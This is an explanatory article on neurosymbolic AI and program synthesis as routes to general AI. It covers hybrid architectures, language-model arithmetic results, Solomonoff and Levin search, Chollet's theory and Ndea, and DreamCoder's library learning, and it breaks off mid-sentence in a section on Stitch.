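# Hybrid neurosymbolic and program-synthesis proposals for reaching general AI

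## What hybrid proposals claim, and the terms they use

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. Some of its researchers treat the combination as a useful engineering method, while others claim that no machine will reach general intelligence without it. Opponents of this claim expect neural networks, given enough data and computing power, to learn whatever the symbolic parts do. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether they thought neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, and the vast majority said no, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*

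### Networks, language models and symbolic systems

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. To train one, engineers repeatedly feed it examples, measure the error in its output and nudge every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up applying. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Szeider's course slides, *Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), describe its use as text completion, in which the model continues the text it receives and keeps no memory between calls. Developers then train the model further to behave like an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned by reinforcement to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

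A symbolic system is a program that manipulates discrete symbols by explicit rules. Examples include logic solvers, which work out what follows from a set of statements; planners, which look for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal; and code interpreters, which execute a program line by line. A person can read the rules and see why the system gave its answer.

Knowledge of the world is hard to write down as rules. The computer scientist Doug Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to express common sense in a logical language, and it now holds more than 25 million axioms. One of them, that people love their children, is not true of everyone. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the feature's author that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". Neural networks handle loose concepts and ordinary language far better,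 but they also make things up and become unreliable on questions far from their training data.

### One multiplication, done both ways

Take 12 × 34. The school method works column by column. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them *a* and *b*. For each column *k*, add up the products of all digit pairs whose positions sum to *k*, and add the carry from the column before:

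Long multiplication computes each digit of a product from the sum *s*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ over all *i* + *j* = *k*. The digit is *c*ₖ = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) mod 10, and the carry is *r*ₖ = ⌊(*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁)/10⌋.

Long multiplication computes 12 × 34 one column at a time, starting from the right. Column 0 is 2 × 4 = 8, so the digit is 8. Column 1 is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 is carried. Column 2 is 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4. The answer is 408. A few lines of code can do the same for thousand-digit numbers without mistakes, but the code cannot work out how many eggs are in twelve boxes of thirty-four until someone translates the question into 12 × 34.

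A neural network has to learn a procedure from examples. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. Networks trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a larger one did no better. A network with only two layers reached 100% when the researchers included the intermediate steps in its training examples at first (for 12 × 34, the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum) and then gradually removed them. So a network that small can represent the procedure, but ordinary training failed to find it. Arguments about hybrids often confuse what networks cannot do with what they do not learn through ordinary training.

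Commercial language models similarly depend on working through intermediate steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 multiplied correctly 14.2% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at its maximal one. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models released up to 2025 to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short Python script and ran it. Gemini still made errors when it did not use the interpreter or miscopied the result, so a hybrid's accuracy also depends on how reliably the network uses its exact component.

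Newer models have become much better at multiplying without writing down their steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33.2% on such a task and GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, although the paper notes possible selection effects for both models. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 scored 35 out of 35 on products of up to nine digits by nine. The same page reports that no model solved the hardest product in May 2025, but that run compared answers with a rounded value, so it may have marked a right answer wrong.

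### Ways of joining the two

Henry Kautz, an American computer scientist, published a widely used classification of neurosymbolic systems in *The Third AI Summer* (2022). It can be simplified to four arrangements, which differ in what the neural network and the symbolic system each do.

In the first arrangement, a network guides a symbolic search. The game of Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far too many for a program to examine. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used networks to predict which few moves were worth exploring, and a conventional search then explored only those. The chess program Stockfish also pairs a network with a search through a tree of legal moves. Program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or reproduces given examples, can work the same way, with the possible programs forming the tree and the network ranking its branches.

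A network can also call a solver. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, describes the usual pipeline, in which a language model translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal one and the solver derives the answer. In a zebra puzzle, for example, a dozen or so clues determine who lives in which of five houses, with which pet, drink and so on. With five attributes there are 120⁵ possible arrangements, about 25 billion. A language model that reasons through the clues in prose has to guess, notice a contradiction, and go back without losing its place. A solver does this mechanically, but its answer is reliable only if the model has translated every clue correctly. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that using a solver helped weaker models, and helped on hard puzzles that need repeated backtracking. Strong models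 already did well on shallow word problems without one.

Third, a symbolic verifier, a program that decides whether a proposed answer, plan or proof is correct, can supply the training signal. The verifier accepts or rejects each of the network's attempts, and reinforcement learning makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems this way using Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. After training, the network can in principle work without the verifier, though AlphaProof still uses it.

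The last arrangement puts the rules into the network itself. Logic tensor networks, for example, give each logical statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training penalises the network for outputs that make the stated rules less true. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, calls this arrangement integration and calls a system with separate neural and symbolic components a hybrid system. His example of a useful rule is transitivity: if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. The rule holds for towers of blocks and for written digits, and for any number of objects. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, concede that a network may still violate the rules in its training objective after training.

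### Proposing and checking

Three of the four arrangements use some version of the same loop, in which a network proposes an answer, a symbolic system checks it, and the network proposes another if the answer fails.

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At least one of them therefore succeeds with probability

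1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.1 of answering correctly on each independent attempt, it has about an 88% chance of producing at least one correct answer in *k* = 20 attempts, and a 99% chance in 44. The extra attempts help only if a verifier can identify which answer to keep.

In a long calculation that nobody checks, by contrast, repetition works against the model. Bie and colleagues found that the models' carrying mistakes in addition looked largely random and independent, so a sum with *n* difficult carries comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the chance of an error at each carry. If *p* is 1% and there are 100 such carries, that probability is 0.37.

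The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and a model's attempts at the same problem usually resemble each other. A model that always solves the same ten problems out of a hundred and never solves the other ninety has an average success rate of 0.1, but after twenty attempts at each problem it has still solved only ten.

The verifier must also be correct. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. With *p* = 0.1, the first answer it accepts is right only 69% of the time (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05)), and allowing more attempts does not raise that figure.

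If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the loop needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which means ten when *p* is 0.1 and a million when *p* is one in a million. The network helps mainly by raising *p*. Whether anyone can build a practical verifier depends on the subject. Checking a finished zebra puzzle takes seconds, and Lean can check a formal proof without human help, but the only way to check a business strategy is to try it.

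### The hybrid thesis and the absorption view

The hybrid thesis is the claim that general AI needs neural networks combined with symbolic machinery. Belle and Marcus argue that this combination is likely necessary for progress, mainly because reliable answers require an explicit model of the world, but that it is not sufficient. The faults they see in purely neural systems include a need for large amounts of data, opacity, a lack of guarantees, and poor performance in conditions unlike those of training.

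Stated this broadly, the thesis is hard to refute. A code interpreter manipulates discrete symbols by explicit rules, so a chatbot that runs Python is already a neurosymbolic system. Belle and Marcus note in passing that it is debatable whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. d'Avila Garcez says that taking in and producing text does not make a language model neurosymbolic, but running the code it writes does. To be testable, the thesis must specify where the symbolic machinery has to sit, and there are three versions of it.

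On the design version, people must design symbolic machinery into the system's architecture. d'Avila Garcez defends something close to this, since he wants developers to use formal logic to shape the network's architecture or its training objective. The design version gains support if systems with such machinery keep their lead on unfamiliar problems as general models grow, and loses support if general models catch up on the tasks the machinery was designed for. Evidence that hybrids need less training data is easier to find, but it supports a weaker claim. Researcher Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American that a purely neural system would need 700,000 examples to answer questions about objects in a scene with 99% accuracy, and that hers, with symbolic reasoning added, needed a tenth of that. This is a good reason to build hybrids, but it does not show that purely neural systems can't reach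 general AI.

The tool version requires no particular architecture, only that a general model call exact programs when it runs. Kautz is its plainest advocate. His University of Virginia research page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, gives the aim as equipping language models with formal reasoning tools and lists his 2025 paper *Tools Are All You Need*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the best-known champion of hybrids, leans the same way. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a good hybrid as one that picks the right set of tools for the job. The tool version is right if models without tools keep making errors that a simple program would avoid, however much training they receive, and wrong if they become as reliable without tools using an acceptable amount of computation. The perfect scores on nine-digit products are evidence against it at that length, but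 a defender can always ask for longer numbers, such as ninety digits. Differences in computation complicate the comparison here too. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) found that small models using the logic solver Z3 were more accurate than the much larger DeepSeek R1 with about a fifth of the computation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 also came close to a perfect score.

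In the training version, a model needs exact checkers while it learns but not afterwards. Few people argue for this under any name, but developers rely on something like it when they train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. One could test it by training two models that differ only in whether they had exact verification, then comparing them without tools. A large and lasting lead for the model with exact verification would support the claim, and a model that did as well with only human or neural grading would refute it.

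The opposing position is the absorption view, which holds that scaled neural models learn to do what the symbolic components did, making those components unnecessary. Among prominent critics of hybrids, Richard Sutton comes nearest to this view. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods backed by computing power beat hand-built knowledge, and he said in the same magazine feature that adding a manually crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, a founder of modern neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with neural-network learning, which rejects hybrids but doesn't commit him to the absorption view. Evidence for the view grows each time someone removes a symbolic part from a working system and a larger or better-trained network makes up the loss, while it is evidence against the view if removing a part still hurts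 performance after several generations of models.

The absorption view and the training version can both be partly right. A network may learn to work without a solver because a solver checked its answers during training. The remaining disagreement would then be whether another source of feedback would have worked.

### What proponents mean by general AI

People who agreed on all of the above would still talk past each other, because they don't share a definition of "general AI". The magazine feature uses a common one, AI that reasons and transfers knowledge between situations as well as humans do. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, would count a flexible "conductor" that coordinates neural and symbolic parts in any domain of knowledge as general AI, which comes close to making the hybrid thesis true by definition. d'Avila Garcez measures general intelligence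 by the ability to adapt to novelty from only a few examples. His view is similar to that of the computer scientist François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

The significance of the multiplication results depends on how general AI is defined. If it means doing most intellectual work reliably, a network that has learned to multiply without a calculator removes one argument for giving it a calculator. If it means learning efficiently, the same result is almost uninformative without knowing how many examples and how much computation the network needed, and OpenAI's outside testers don't have those figures for GPT-5.5.

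## Learning as a search for programs

A learner that sees only a few examples has to guess well about what produced them. The sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 can be reproduced by a program that lists the five numbers or by one that starts at 2 and keeps doubling. Only the doubling program predicts the next number. It also stays almost the same length as the sequence grows, while the list gets longer. This suggests a general definition of learning as finding a short program that reproduces the data.

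### Solomonoff's prior and Levin's search

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a theory of prediction in 1964. Write every program as a string of bits for a universal computer, one that can run any program, and choose the code so that no program is the beginning of another. A program of *l* bits gets the weight 2⁻ˡ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of some data *x*, before any other evidence, is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*:

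*M*(*x*) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

To predict what comes next, the learner drops the programs that contradict the data so far and compares the weights of the rest. A surviving program of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. If a random process generates the sequence and the shortest program describing that process has *K* bits, the squared differences between Solomonoff's predicted probabilities and the true ones have an expected total of at most about 0.35*K* over an infinite sequence. The learner therefore makes few large errors when the process is simple.

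No computer can carry out the method. To calculate *M*(*x*), it would have to determine which programs eventually print *x*. A program that has run for a year without printing anything may be about to finish or may be stuck in a loop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. A computer can approach *M*(*x*) from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close its estimate is.

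Leonid Levin, then working in the Soviet Union, described a search in 1973 that a computer can run for any problem where a program can check a proposed answer. In round *k*, the search runs every program of *l* bits, for each *l* up to *k*, for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps. Shorter programs thus get more time, and a program stuck in a loop uses up only its allowance. Because the weights 2⁻ˡ of all the programs add up to at most 1, round *k* takes at most 2ᵏ steps. A program of *l* bits that needs *t* steps finishes in the first round where 2ᵏ is at least 2ˡ × *t*, so the whole search takes time of order 2ˡ × *t*.

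The factor 2ˡ makes Levin search impractical. Finding a 100-bit program, which is shorter than thirteen characters of ordinary text, could take about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

### What a good guess saves

Practical program synthesis searches over programs built from larger pieces than bits. These building blocks come from a domain-specific language, a small programming language designed for one kind of problem. With 20 blocks, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences of length 5, which a computer testing a million per second can check in about three seconds. There are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, sequences of length 10, which would take about 118 days, and those of length 11 would take six and a half years.

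A neural network can cut this down by estimating, from the examples, how likely each block is to come next. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its blocks. If the network gives the correct block a probability of 0.5 at each of ten steps, the correct program has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Best-first search tests programs from most to least probable. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, at most 1,024 programs can have a probability of 1/1,024 or above, so the search finds the correct program within 1,024 tests. Even if running the network slows the search to a hundred programs a second, it ends within about ten seconds.

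Without guidance, each block takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, to specify, so a program of ten blocks takes 43 bits. The network shortens the code for the right program to ten bits. Levin's trade-off still applies, since the search takes about 2 to the power of the code length.

The saving disappears quickly as the guesses get worse:

| Probability given to each correct block | Candidates tested, at most | Time at a million a second |
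|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
| 0.2 | 9.8 million | 10 seconds |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 0.05 (no guidance) | 10¹³ | 118 days |

Below 0.05, the guidance slows the search by moving the correct program towards the back of the queue. If the network gives any block in the correct program a probability of zero, the search never finds that program. Designers can prevent this by blending the network's estimates with equal odds for every block. With 90% network and 10% equal odds, no block's probability falls below 0.005. The search then finds a program with nine good guesses and one complete miss within about 240,000 candidates, which takes a quarter of a second. However, a program with ten good guesses now takes up to about 2,600 candidates instead of 1,024.

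*Narcissus* (2026) uses a language model to guide program search. The system asks the model for candidate programs, estimates from them which blocks tend to occur in which contexts, and then searches with those estimates. On one group of tasks the model's own programs solved 15%, or 13% counting only programs written in the language that the search used. Guided search roughly tripled that share, because even wrong programs contained usable fragments. Three rounds of asking the model to repair its failures solved only three more tasks. On tasks about manipulating strings of bits, however, the model's programs carried little useful information, and a search with one fixed set of probabilities per task broke down. According to *Narcissus*, only regularisation, which limits how strongly a few proposals can steer the search, kept its own system from breaking down too.

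### Neural guidance before large language models

DeepCoder, a system that Balog and colleagues published in 2017, used a network trained to predict from pairs of inputs and outputs which functions the program would contain. A conventional search then tried the likely functions first. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review, credits this basic kind of guidance with making search about ten times faster.

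A search can also reason backwards from the desired output, rather than only enumerating programs. Excel's Flash Fill feature, for instance, works out a text transformation from an example, such as "Ada Lovelace" becoming "A. Lovelace". The program might produce this output as a single piece or join several pieces. If it joins pieces, the deductive search splits the example into smaller ones, whose outputs are "A", the full stop and space, and "Lovelace". Every program built this way fits the example, but most are still useless, like the one that prints "A. Lovelace" whatever the name.

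Microsoft Research's *Neural-Guided Deductive Search* (2018) uses a neural network to predict, at each branch, how well the best program down that branch will work on new inputs, and skips the unpromising branches. Each sub-problem is independent, so every decision in a search can serve as a training example, and 385 text tasks yielded more than 400,000 such examples. Given one example per task, the system matched the accuracy of PROSE, Microsoft's purely symbolic system, with an average speed-up of 67% and up to twelvefold on some tasks. Neither DeepCoder nor the purely neural RobustFill matched it on both accuracy and speed, even with up to three examples per task.

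A 67% speed-up is much smaller than the ten-billion-fold saving calculated above because PROSE already did most of the pruning by logic, leaving less for the network to save. The symbolic part also guaranteed that each program fitted the example, which RobustFill could not do.

### Chollet's theory of intelligence

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, has made program search the centre of a theory of general intelligence. His definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills comes from his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which also gives a way to score it. A system earns more credit for a task the further it has to go beyond the situations it has met, and less credit the more it knew or practised beforehand. Leaving aside some weights, the credit for each task is

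generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

and intelligence is the average over many tasks. A chess program that learned from a hundred games would score higher than an equally strong one that learned from a hundred million. Chollet defines these quantities through the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. ARC-AGI, his collection of puzzles with coloured grids, is a practical substitute. Each puzzle is new and assumes little beyond counting and basic geometry.

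In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) compare skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect any two. They describe a language model as a large store of skills that users retrieve by prompting. They place knowledge on a scale that runs from stored facts (2 + 2 = 4), through patterns that work near familiar cases, to general procedures such as an algorithm for addition. The next level is the ability to produce new procedures, and the last is the ability to do so from very little information, which is what Chollet means by general AI.

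To climb this scale, a system must abstract, which means recognizing that two things are alike and dropping the details that differ. Chollet holds that there are exactly two ways to do this. Continuous abstraction, which he calls value-centric, measures distances. Two photographs of cats lie close together in a network's internal space, and the network merges them into something like a typical cat. Discrete abstraction, which he calls program-centric, looks for structures that match exactly. A routine that adds up prices and one that adds up rainfall have the same steps in the same order, so a programmer replaces both with one routine that adds up any list. In his view, transformers are very good at continuous abstraction and badly suited to discrete abstraction. Discrete program search has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it can learn from a handful of examples but runs into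 combinatorial explosion.

He proposes combining the two so that each makes up for the other's weakness. A chess player uses intuition to choose a few lines and then calculates them exactly. Similarly, a traveller with a map of the Paris metro can guess the right direction before working out where to change trains. Networks could guide a program search in the same way by arranging programs in a continuous space where nearby programs behave alike, which would narrow down where to search. They could also turn raw input into discrete objects for the search to work on.

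### Ndea

Chollet left Google and started Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, in January 2025. The Decoder reported in *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* that the company considered program synthesis and deep learning equally important. Chollet gave the company "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people.

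By 2026 he was describing a more radical project. In an interview clip that Ndea posted in April, he called it an alternative to deep learning and named its method "symbolic descent". The full interview, Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), came out in late March. According to an automatic summary, Summify's *François Chollet*, the aim is to replace the fitted curves of deep learning with the most concise symbolic model that explains the data, and Chollet put the chance of success at around 10 to 15%.

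The principle behind this, minimum description length, is a practical relative of Solomonoff's prior. It picks the model that minimises

length of the model + length of the corrections the model still needs.

The hard part is finding that model. Gradient descent works because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, so the error has a slope to follow. Programs have no such slope, because changing a plus sign to a multiplication sign can alter every answer. Symbolic descent would need some other way to tell which edits lead towards a better program, and Chollet has publicly described the goal but not the procedure. Neural networks apparently still have a role, because in February 2026 Ndea was advertising for specialists in deep learning and reinforcement learning to guide its search. In a mailing-list message that month, *Research Positions in Program Synthesis at Ndea*,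 company researcher Hocquette (2026) described the work as logic-based reasoning combined with guided search, with ARC as the test.

Ndea has not yet published enough to test the idea. Its public posts in the first half of 2026 were mostly podcast interviews, clips of Chollet and job adverts, and included no system or benchmark result. *Ndea*, a profile by the company's investor Y Combinator, lists 15 staff and no product. Ndea's podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, has discussed a paper by Céline Hocquette that splits each example into facts about its individual elements and learns rules linking the input facts to the output facts. The method improved learning from few examples on text, lists and ARC-style puzzles, but the paper dates from August 2024, before Ndea launched.

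### Hidden knowledge, vague concepts and networks as programs

Which programs count as short depends on the language. The choice of language can determine the result when there are only three examples, though in theory its effect becomes negligible with enough data, because any universal language can imitate any other using a fixed number of extra bits. Suppose a puzzle requires reflecting a shape. If "reflect" is one of the language's 20 blocks, the solution may take three blocks, and there are only 8,000 programs of that length. Without "reflect", the solution may take ten blocks, and there are about 10¹³ programs of that length. Much of the success credited to the search therefore comes from including "reflect" in the language.

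Chollet's definition already accounts for this, since prior knowledge counts against a system's score. Defenders can add that a language model's training data contains far more knowledge than a list of 20 blocks, and that people can at least inspect the list. Both points are fair, but neither explains how a system would get the right blocks for an unfamiliar problem. DreamCoder, which adds pieces of its earlier solutions to its programming language, is the best-known attempt to solve this.

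Perception is a harder case. Nobody has written a short program that recognises a cat in a photograph, and common-sense rules like those in Cyc need long lists of exceptions. Minimum description length gives a reason for this other than insufficient search. A 50-bit rule that separates cats from other animals with a 10% error rate needs about 0.47 additional bits per photograph to record its mistakes. A network with a million 16-bit weights and a 1% error rate takes up 16 million bits, plus only 0.08 bits per photograph for its mistakes. For a thousand photographs, the rule gives the shorter total description, at about 520 bits. For a billion, the network needs about 97 million bits and the rule about 469 million. The same principle therefore favours short programs when data is scarce and large networks when the world is messy and data is plentiful.

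Chollet's 2024 answer was to leave perception to neural networks. Two papers featured on Ndea's podcast divide the work this way. One uses vision-language models to process images for a symbolic program, and the other combines Flash Fill's handling of structure with GPT-3's handling of meaning. The symbolic part then inherits any mistake the network makes about what is in the picture. If symbolic descent is to replace deep learning outright, Chollet would have to show that concise programs can handle perception too.

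Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), went as far as they could without a neural network. Their program AlexNot searches for programs that compress the data, using hand-written pattern-matchers as its intuition. It solves some ARC puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each and recovers known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. Grids and equations are already divided into discrete parts, so these results are little evidence that the method would work on photographs. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they treat language and perception as additional guides to what counts as simple.

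A more basic objection is that a trained network is itself a program. Its architecture and weights specify a computation, and gradient descent is the method that found it. Training a language model also minimises a code length, because a token that the model predicts with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to record. Chollet accepts part of this. He compared a language model to a continuous database of millions of programs that interpolates between its entries, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. The remaining disagreement is about which programs gradient descent can find.

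Chollet's 2024 claims about the limits of deep learning were too strong. He said that language models handle only tasks resembling ones they have memorised, and that they can decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, only for common shifts. He applied this limit to all deep learning. GPT-5.5's correct nine-digit products, worked without written steps, are hard to reconcile with such a limit. The small transformers that learned multiplication only after a special training schedule support at most a weaker claim about ordinary training. Neither result bears on how efficiently networks learn, which is the part of the theory Chollet cares about most. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would change his mind about language models if he saw a critical mass of cases in which they adapted to truly novel tasks.

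He later treated OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a form of program search. In remarks reproduced in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributed its cost, sometimes thousands of dollars for a single puzzle, to the huge number of paths it explores. He also noted that its "programs" are instructions in ordinary language, so another model has to evaluate them, and that evaluation may fail on unfamiliar problems. Executable code can be tested by running it on the examples. A reasoning model that writes Python and tests it this way avoids the problem, but only by calling an exact program, as the tool version of the hybrid thesis requires.

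## Learning a library of reusable program parts

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is an example of library learning. It adds pieces of its solutions to its language, and later searches can use each piece in a single step, so people need to supply only a small language at the start.

### DreamCoder's three phases

DreamCoder usually trains on 100 to 200 tasks from one domain, such as editing text or drawing figures. Most tasks consist of a few inputs with the correct outputs. The system typically repeats a cycle of three phases about 20 times.

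In the waking phase, DreamCoder tries to solve the tasks using a best-first search guided by a neural network. For each task it solves, it keeps up to five programs, favoring those that are shortest in its current language.

The abstraction phase looks for code that the solutions have in common. Suppose DreamCoder has learned one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Both walk down the list and rebuild it, but one computes *x* + *x* at each step and the other computes *x* − 1. Because this difference sits in the middle of the code, the programs share no complete fragment worth saving. DreamCoder therefore rewrites *x* + *x* as a doubling function applied to *x*, and *x* − 1 as a subtracting function applied to *x*. The programs are then identical except for the function, and the common part becomes a block that applies any function to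 every element of a list, which programmers call "map". The two programs have about 10¹⁴ equivalent rewritings. DreamCoder stores them in a shared structure of about a million nodes that takes minutes to build, whereas listing them one by one would take centuries.

The dreaming phase trains the network. A couple of hundred tasks are too few, so DreamCoder invents more. It builds random programs from its library and runs them on inputs from the real tasks. Each program's inputs and outputs become the examples for a new task. DreamCoder then searches for the most probable program that solves the task, because the random one may include pointless steps, such as reversing a list twice. The network learns to predict this solution from the examples. Half of its training tasks are invented, and half are real ones the system has already solved.

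A better library makes the invented tasks more useful. When DreamCoder learned to draw, its first random programs mostly produced simple line segments. After 20 cycles, its random programs combined drawing routines from the library into elaborate figures, which gave the network much more to learn from.

### What a new block saves and what it costs

DreamCoder chooses the library that minimises

length of the library + Σ length of the shortest rewriting of each solved program in that library,

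where the length of a piece of code is −log₂ of its probability. This applies minimum description length to a whole collection of programs. The first term keeps DreamCoder from storing everything it has ever written, and the second rewards blocks that many programs use. The system stops adding blocks when no further block lowers the total.

If ten programs share a six-symbol fragment, writing it out each time takes 60 symbols. Making it a library block takes six symbols to define it and one to call it in each program, for a total of 16. In general, moving a fragment of *s* symbols that occurs in *n* programs into the library saves *n*(*s* − 1) − *s* symbols. For a six-symbol fragment, this saves four symbols if it occurs in two programs but adds one if it occurs in only one.

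The saving in search is much larger. A ten-step program that contains the fragment now takes five steps, because one call replaces six steps. The search covers about 4 million programs (21⁵, for five steps and 21 blocks) instead of about 10¹³ (20¹⁰, for ten steps and 20 blocks). At a million programs a second, it takes four seconds instead of 118 days.

Programs that don't use the new block become harder to find. Growing the library from 20 blocks to 21 raises the number of ten-step programs by 63%, from 20¹⁰ to 21¹⁰. If the library grows to 40 blocks and a ten-step program uses none of the new ones, the search takes 1,024 times as long. Even if new blocks shorten a program from ten steps to five, the search is no faster once the library reaches 400 blocks, because 400⁵ equals 20¹⁰.

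Ellis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between depth (the number of steps in a program) and breadth (the number of plausible blocks at each step). Search time grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth. The library reduces depth but adds breadth, and the network reduces breadth by ruling out most blocks. If the network gives each correct block in the five-step program a probability of 0.5, the search needs at most 32 attempts.

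### DreamCoder's results

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains. The table gives results for five.

| Domain | Tasks | Result after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 128 for training, 108 for testing | 79.6% of test tasks within ten minutes, up from 3.7% |
| Drawing figures | 160, half for testing | nearly 100% of test tasks |
| Building block towers | 107, half for testing | nearly 100% of test tasks |
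| Laws of physics | 60 | 93% |
| Basic list programs | 20 | 100% |

The physics and basic list results count tasks the system practised on, so they are weaker evidence of generalisation. In the other three domains, DreamCoder wrote programs for a further 218 list problems, for patterns in strings such as dates and prices, and for curves fitted to data.

For the 218 list problems, DreamCoder learned about 20 new functions, building later ones from earlier ones. It first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest element, then the *n*th largest, and finally to sort. Its sorting program calls five functions, while the same program written in the starting language has 32 calls. Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding the longer version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

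To find out which parts mattered, they removed either the network or the ability to add blocks. The full system solved the most test tasks in every domain. The alternatives included versions lacking a phase and a search that spent 24 hours on each task, and none solved more than 60% of the tasks in drawing or tower building. Systems with deeper libraries, in which blocks call other learned blocks, tended to have higher solve rates (a correlation of 0.79), and the network improved results at every depth. Both the neural and the symbolic half were necessary for these results in 2020, but the comparison was easier than it would be today because none of the alternatives was a large language model.

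Given an hour and eight processors per problem, DreamCoder solved 84.3% of the text-editing test problems from a 2017 program-synthesis competition. CVC4, the best entrant, solved 82.4% with the same resources. DreamCoder used a single library that it had learned, while the competition supplied a different hand-made set of program parts for each problem. Specialised text-editing solvers such as Flash Fill had already reached the maximum score on newer problems of this kind.

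Training took about a day on 20 to 100 processors in most domains, a lot of computation for a hundred or so small problems.

### The choice of starting language

A sceptic can object that DreamCoder's success depended heavily on its designers' choices. For the 218 list problems and for text editing, the starting language already included "map" and similar general routines. The designers also chose the tasks and a network architecture to suit each kind of input. A system can only extract routines that the solved tasks have in common, so a well-chosen set of tasks guides it towards particular routines.

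The 20 basic list programs were partly an answer to this objection. Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and a general means of recursion, which lets a program call itself. DreamCoder rediscovered "map", "filter" and two more general routines, "fold" and "unfold", from which the others can be built. So it can build a good language from very little, but it needed five days on 64 processors to solve exercises from an introductory programming course. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so little was unlikely to be the best route to AI and recommended starting with rich general knowledge.

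*Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) presents a method that searches directly for a language in which every training task has a solution, whereas DreamCoder has to solve some tasks before it can extract blocks from the solutions. The paper also proves that, in certain cases, an algorithm can determine whether such a language exists. Someone still has to choose the base language in which the method defines the new one.

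DreamCoder's domains were also small and tidy. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that they had concentrated on problems with exact symbolic solutions, and that handling common sense and ordinary language would need much more innovation. DreamCoder learned each of its eight domains separately, with no shared library.

### Faster compression and a language model that names the parts

DreamCoder's abstraction phase becomes very slow as programs get longer, because it rewrites the programs before looking for shared code. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, which builds candidate blocks directly. For example, three programs might contain 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + *x*) and 3 + *x* × (2 + 1). Stitch starts from a template with gaps, such as 3 + □, and fills in the gaps step by step until it reaches 3 + *a* × *b*, which fits all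 three.

A good block is both large and widely usable, so Stitch roughly maximises
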